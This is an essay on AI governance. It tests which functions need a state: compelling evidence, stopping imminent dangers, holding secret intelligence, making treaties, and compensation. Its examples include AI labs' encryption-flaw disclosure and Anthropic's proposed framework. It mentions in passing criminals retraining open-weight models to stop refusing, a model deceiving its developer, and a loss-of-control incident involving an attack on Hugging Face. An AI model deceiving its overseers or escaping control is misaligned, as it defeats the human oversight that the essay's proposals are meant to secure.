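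Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. A criminal can retrain such a model to stop refusing harmful requests and run it on his own machines, where nobody else keeps a log. He is hard to find and probably can't pay damages. The developer is easier to find, and since it can't recall the copies, strict liability could give it a reason to test the model thoroughly before publishing. That won't work if the developer is in a country that ignores American judgments. Any researcher can study a published model without asking permission, but thousands of people may have copies by the time she finds a danger.

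A foreign government that steals unpublished model weights is immune from most lawsuits. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American accused Ethiopia's government of infecting his computer in Maryland with spyware. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because American law lets people sue a foreign state for this kind of wrong only if all of it happened in the United States. People harmed by a stolen model could sue the developer for guarding it badly, but reasonable security may not stop a government's best hackers, and insurers often exclude attacks by states.

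Lawsuits and insurance could both fail after a pandemic made with AI help. The culprit may be dead or unknown, and he may have asked three companies' models for different pieces of advice, each of which looked harmless. Nobody could pay for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) points out that a virus spreads and evolves without any further action by the attacker, so a small breach can become a large one. Anthropic wants the law to require companies that make DNA to order to check both the sequence and the customer. Many already do so voluntarily, but a customer whom one company turns away can try another that doesn't check.

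### From failures to functions

These failures suggest six functions that may need a state:

- compelling evidence and participation from firms that would not consent
- stopping an imminent danger when damages afterwards would be useless
- holding secret intelligence when publishing a danger would make it worse
- acting against criminals and foreign states that victims can't sue
- making treaties when the danger comes from another country
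- paying for losses too extreme for any firm or insurer

Hadfield and Freedman would add a more general function: deciding how much risk to accept in exchange for AI's benefits. They regard this as a question of values, which a government can answer on the public's behalf, whereas a private standards body, they write, "speaks for its members".

The test shows where private mechanisms fail, but a state may fail there too. In 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. Supporters of a state power therefore need to show that nobody else could use it well, and they also need some evidence that governments do.

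### Two companies with a secret

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, while testing models they had not yet released, that some of the encryption internet users depend on has mathematical weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December but named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

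Private mechanisms are poorly suited to this problem. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so there is no careless firm to sue. Publishing the details would help attackers before banks and governments could change their systems. Somebody has to persuade many organisations to replace their encryption while keeping the details secret.

The government could do some of this. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, urged the owners and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Federal agencies already had deadlines for the change, from 2030 for the most important systems to 2035 for the rest. Eight technology companies publicly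 backed the government's push. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called the NSA's warning "quite rare" (quoted in Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

The public cannot check what it has been told about the encryption flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI say their models found. The NSA and two other agencies said jointly that the flaws posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but on the same day the NSA alone called them "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), which raises the concern that such knowledge is becoming the private property of two companies and a few officials.

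The episode is good evidence that developers with dangerous knowledge want a government to share it with, but weaker evidence that they need a regulator. The developers describe going to the government promptly and mention no law requiring it, though a less responsible company might have kept quiet or sold what it knew.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had handled another discovery more openly. One of its models had made theoretical progress against lattice cryptography, which some of the newer standards use. The company showed the results to outside cryptographers as well as the government, and then published them. Openness was safer here than it would have been for the secret weaknesses, because the lattice results didn't affect current systems in practice. But the case shows that independent experts can review dangerous research before the public sees it.

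### Do government inspectors make anyone safer?

Some people doubt that agencies improve safety even in ordinary industries. California's workplace inspections are a good test, because the state chooses some of the workplaces at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen.

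After the inspections, injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The margins of error are wide, roughly 2 to 18 per cent for injury rates and 8 to 51 per cent for costs. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

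The inspections were random, but Levine and colleagues did not know exactly which other firms had been in the draw, so they picked a comparison group of uninspected firms from the same industries and regions. Because this group was not random, reviewers rated the evidence of cause and effect as "moderate" in the Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, which takes its title from the study.

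The same researchers later studied a true lottery, which the federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, used between 2001 and 2010 to choose which unusually dangerous workplaces to inspect. Among 13,251 workplaces, those chosen had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over the next few years. The reduction was 4 per cent at the workplaces that inspectors actually visited. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual standard of 5 per cent. These figures come from *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the charity that funded the research.

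Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries on average, or about $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs. Government inspectors probably make dangerous workplaces somewhat safer at a modest cost, though the larger trial suggests a smaller benefit than the Californian study did.

The result is hard to apply to frontier AI. A missing guard on a saw is easier to spot than a deceptive model, and injuries, unlike catastrophes, are common enough for researchers to count. Inspections don't always help even in ordinary industries, as the extra inspections in Gujarat showed.

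### A developer asks for binding rules

Anthropic, one of the companies a regulator would control, is asking for regulation. Its framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator enough access to publish a review of it. In high-stakes cases, evaluators with good ratings from the government could be assigned at random, much as auditors were in the Gujarat experiment. Following the rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

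In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei takes the FAA as his model and compares AI to cars, planes and drugs. He accepts Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so Anthropic decided to support only transparency rules. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough for binding rules.

On 30 November, Amodei went further than the June framework, which would let the government block the deployment of a dangerous model. He now wants the government to be able to stop internal training too, which would matter in cases like the attack on Hugging Face. He also wants a compulsory waiting period before developers can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he opposes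 relying on self-regulation because a single careless developer could endanger everyone, however well the others behave.

Suppose there are six developers, and that a careless one has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, while a careful one has a 0.1 per cent chance. If all six are careless, the total risk is about 6 per cent a year. If five become careful voluntarily, it falls to about 1.5 per cent, and if the sixth joins them, to 0.6 per cent. Voluntary care achieves most of the reduction, but the one careless developer accounts for two-thirds of the remaining risk. It may also gain customers by moving faster, which would tempt the others to become careless again.

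In September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) credits the accord with encouraging other companies to admit outside evaluators. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise risks little except its reputation.

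Anthropic has a commercial interest in its proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei first called for slowing the AI race when his company was leading it. A rule that slowed everyone could help preserve that lead. The November essay came out 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and they rose by 15.9 per cent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors evidently didn't expect the proposals to ruin the company, though one day's share price is poor evidence of anyone's motives.

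Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that some people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. It counts in the company's favour that it has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He could reasonably say that no company can wait that long alone without falling too far behind its rivals. But a company that mainly wanted to slow its rivals would also prefer a law to waiting that long alone.

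It is more useful to look at whom each rule would burden. Anthropic's own framework would leave the company open to lawsuits and would exempt small developers. Neither feature looks like an attempt at regulatory capture. Amodei's call to block more chips from reaching China gives more reason for suspicion, because blocking them would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not it made anyone safer.

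### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics object that the test counts the harms private mechanisms can't control, but not the harms a government could do with its new powers. The Soviet government ran the largest known biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

Amodei shares some of this fear. He writes that AI could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy", because automated drones might obey unlawful orders that soldiers would refuse, and a surveillance system could infer the most private details of every citizen's life. A power to block models would also give officials more leverage in disputes like Hegseth's with Anthropic.

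Sceptics who accept that some of the gaps are real can still insist on limits. The best limits vary with the function.

Only a state can compel evidence and participation. The main danger is that officials will use this power to investigate their critics and leave their friends alone. Legislators can reduce that danger by giving every large developer the same duties and choosing whom to inspect by lottery. California selects some workplaces for inspection this way. A lottery prevents officials from choosing their targets and lets researchers measure whether the inspections work.

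Private enforcement helps if officials are too friendly with the industry. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a citizen can sue a company that breaks its pollution permit. The citizen must give 60 days' notice, and any penalty goes to the Treasury. The company's own pollution reports are public, so the violation is often easy to prove. A similar AI law could let a non-profit sue a developer that skipped a compulsory audit. But federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered an injury or face an imminent one. Someone who lives beside a polluted river can show such an injury more easily than someone who fears a future catastrophe. A developer's rivals could also misuse the right to sue.

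Sceptics have most reason to fear the state's power to stop an imminent danger, because an official can use it quickly and the damage may be hard to undo. Anthropic's framework includes several possible limits on this power. The agency would have to ask a court to block a model. In an emergency it might act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion of the danger. Developers could also challenge a decision through a fast court procedure. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers are broader.

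Narrow triggers can miss real dangers. If the evaluator overlooked a problem, the agency could not act, even if its own staff had noticed it. The attack on Hugging Face might not have been reportable under Anthropic's definition of an incident. That definition counts loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, although an incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. A better trigger would include any serious intrusion into a third party's computers.

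The government would still have some power over AI without a new law. No existing statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs, so a president who wanted to stop one would probably stretch an emergency law, according to a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI's development. The comment also cites *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that one such law did not authorise tariffs. Courts can therefore restrain a president who claims emergency powers, but importers had paid the tariffs for about a year before the ruling. A narrow statute that also barred officials from using broader laws could leave them with less power than they can claim now.

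Expiry dates work best when renewal requires a vote. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since because the law lets them do so without Congress. But a Patriot Act power to collect business records lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to renew it. An AI emergency power should therefore end on a fixed date unless Congress votes to keep it.

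**Holding secret intelligence.** The NSA is tempted to keep software flaws secret because it can use them for spying. It reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Hackers obtained the NSA's tool and published it in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world. A government that learns of a new weakness in the internet's encryption will also be tempted to keep it secret and use it for spying.

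The White House's procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose is a policy that a president can change. Congress could set a deadline for telling the affected companies and require a court's permission for any delay. Independent cryptographers with security clearances could check the government's account, as outsiders did for Anthropic's lattice research. Even with these limits, a few people would know things that the public can't, which seems unavoidable if publication would help attackers.

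**Acting against criminals and foreign states.** Private companies do more of this than one might expect. In 2020 Microsoft obtained a court order to disable servers that controlled Trickbot, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. Microsoft supplied the expertise for the operation under a judge's supervision. This arrangement is a good model for acting against criminals who rely on American servers.

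It doesn't work when the servers are in a hostile country, and letting companies attack foreign computers themselves would be dangerous because they could hit the wrong target or provoke a government. Arrests, sanctions and retaliation should therefore be left to the state, even though the five Chinese officers remain free. Sceptics can reasonably ask that police get a warrant before searching Americans' data, and that officials get a legislature's consent before using emergency powers at home against foreign hackers.

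No company can bind China to a treaty, and Anthropic's *Policy* lists international agreements among the tasks only governments can perform. The United States has already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Sceptics can answer that governments break treaties. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, and the convention had no inspectors to catch it. An AI treaty would need inspections, but governments could use them as an excuse to monitor everyone's computer use. Inspectors could limit themselves to the largest data centres and look at chips and electricity use instead of customers' data. That would protect ordinary users, though it might miss a dangerous model that somebody trained cheaply.

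It also matters whether a state starts with international coordination or domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but its *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting at home. A sceptic might prefer to wait for a treaty, so that American companies don't slow down alone. But the treaty may never come, and a government that can't inspect its own developers will find it hard to promise anything about them.

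Only a government can tax and borrow enough to help the victims of a very large disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set up a fund that paid about $7 billion to more than 5,000 injured people and families of the dead. In return, most of them had to give up their right to sue the airlines.

For AI, that condition would be a mistake if the developer had been careless, because taxpayers would be protecting it from the consequences. The government could pay victims quickly and then sue the developer for the money, so that compensating victims did not also protect shareholders. Like the backstops for insurers, such a fund would weaken developers' incentives to prevent accidents if they could expect to keep their own assets. Legislators should therefore write the government's right to recover the money into the statute before any accident, when the developer is less able to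 argue that it is too important to fail.
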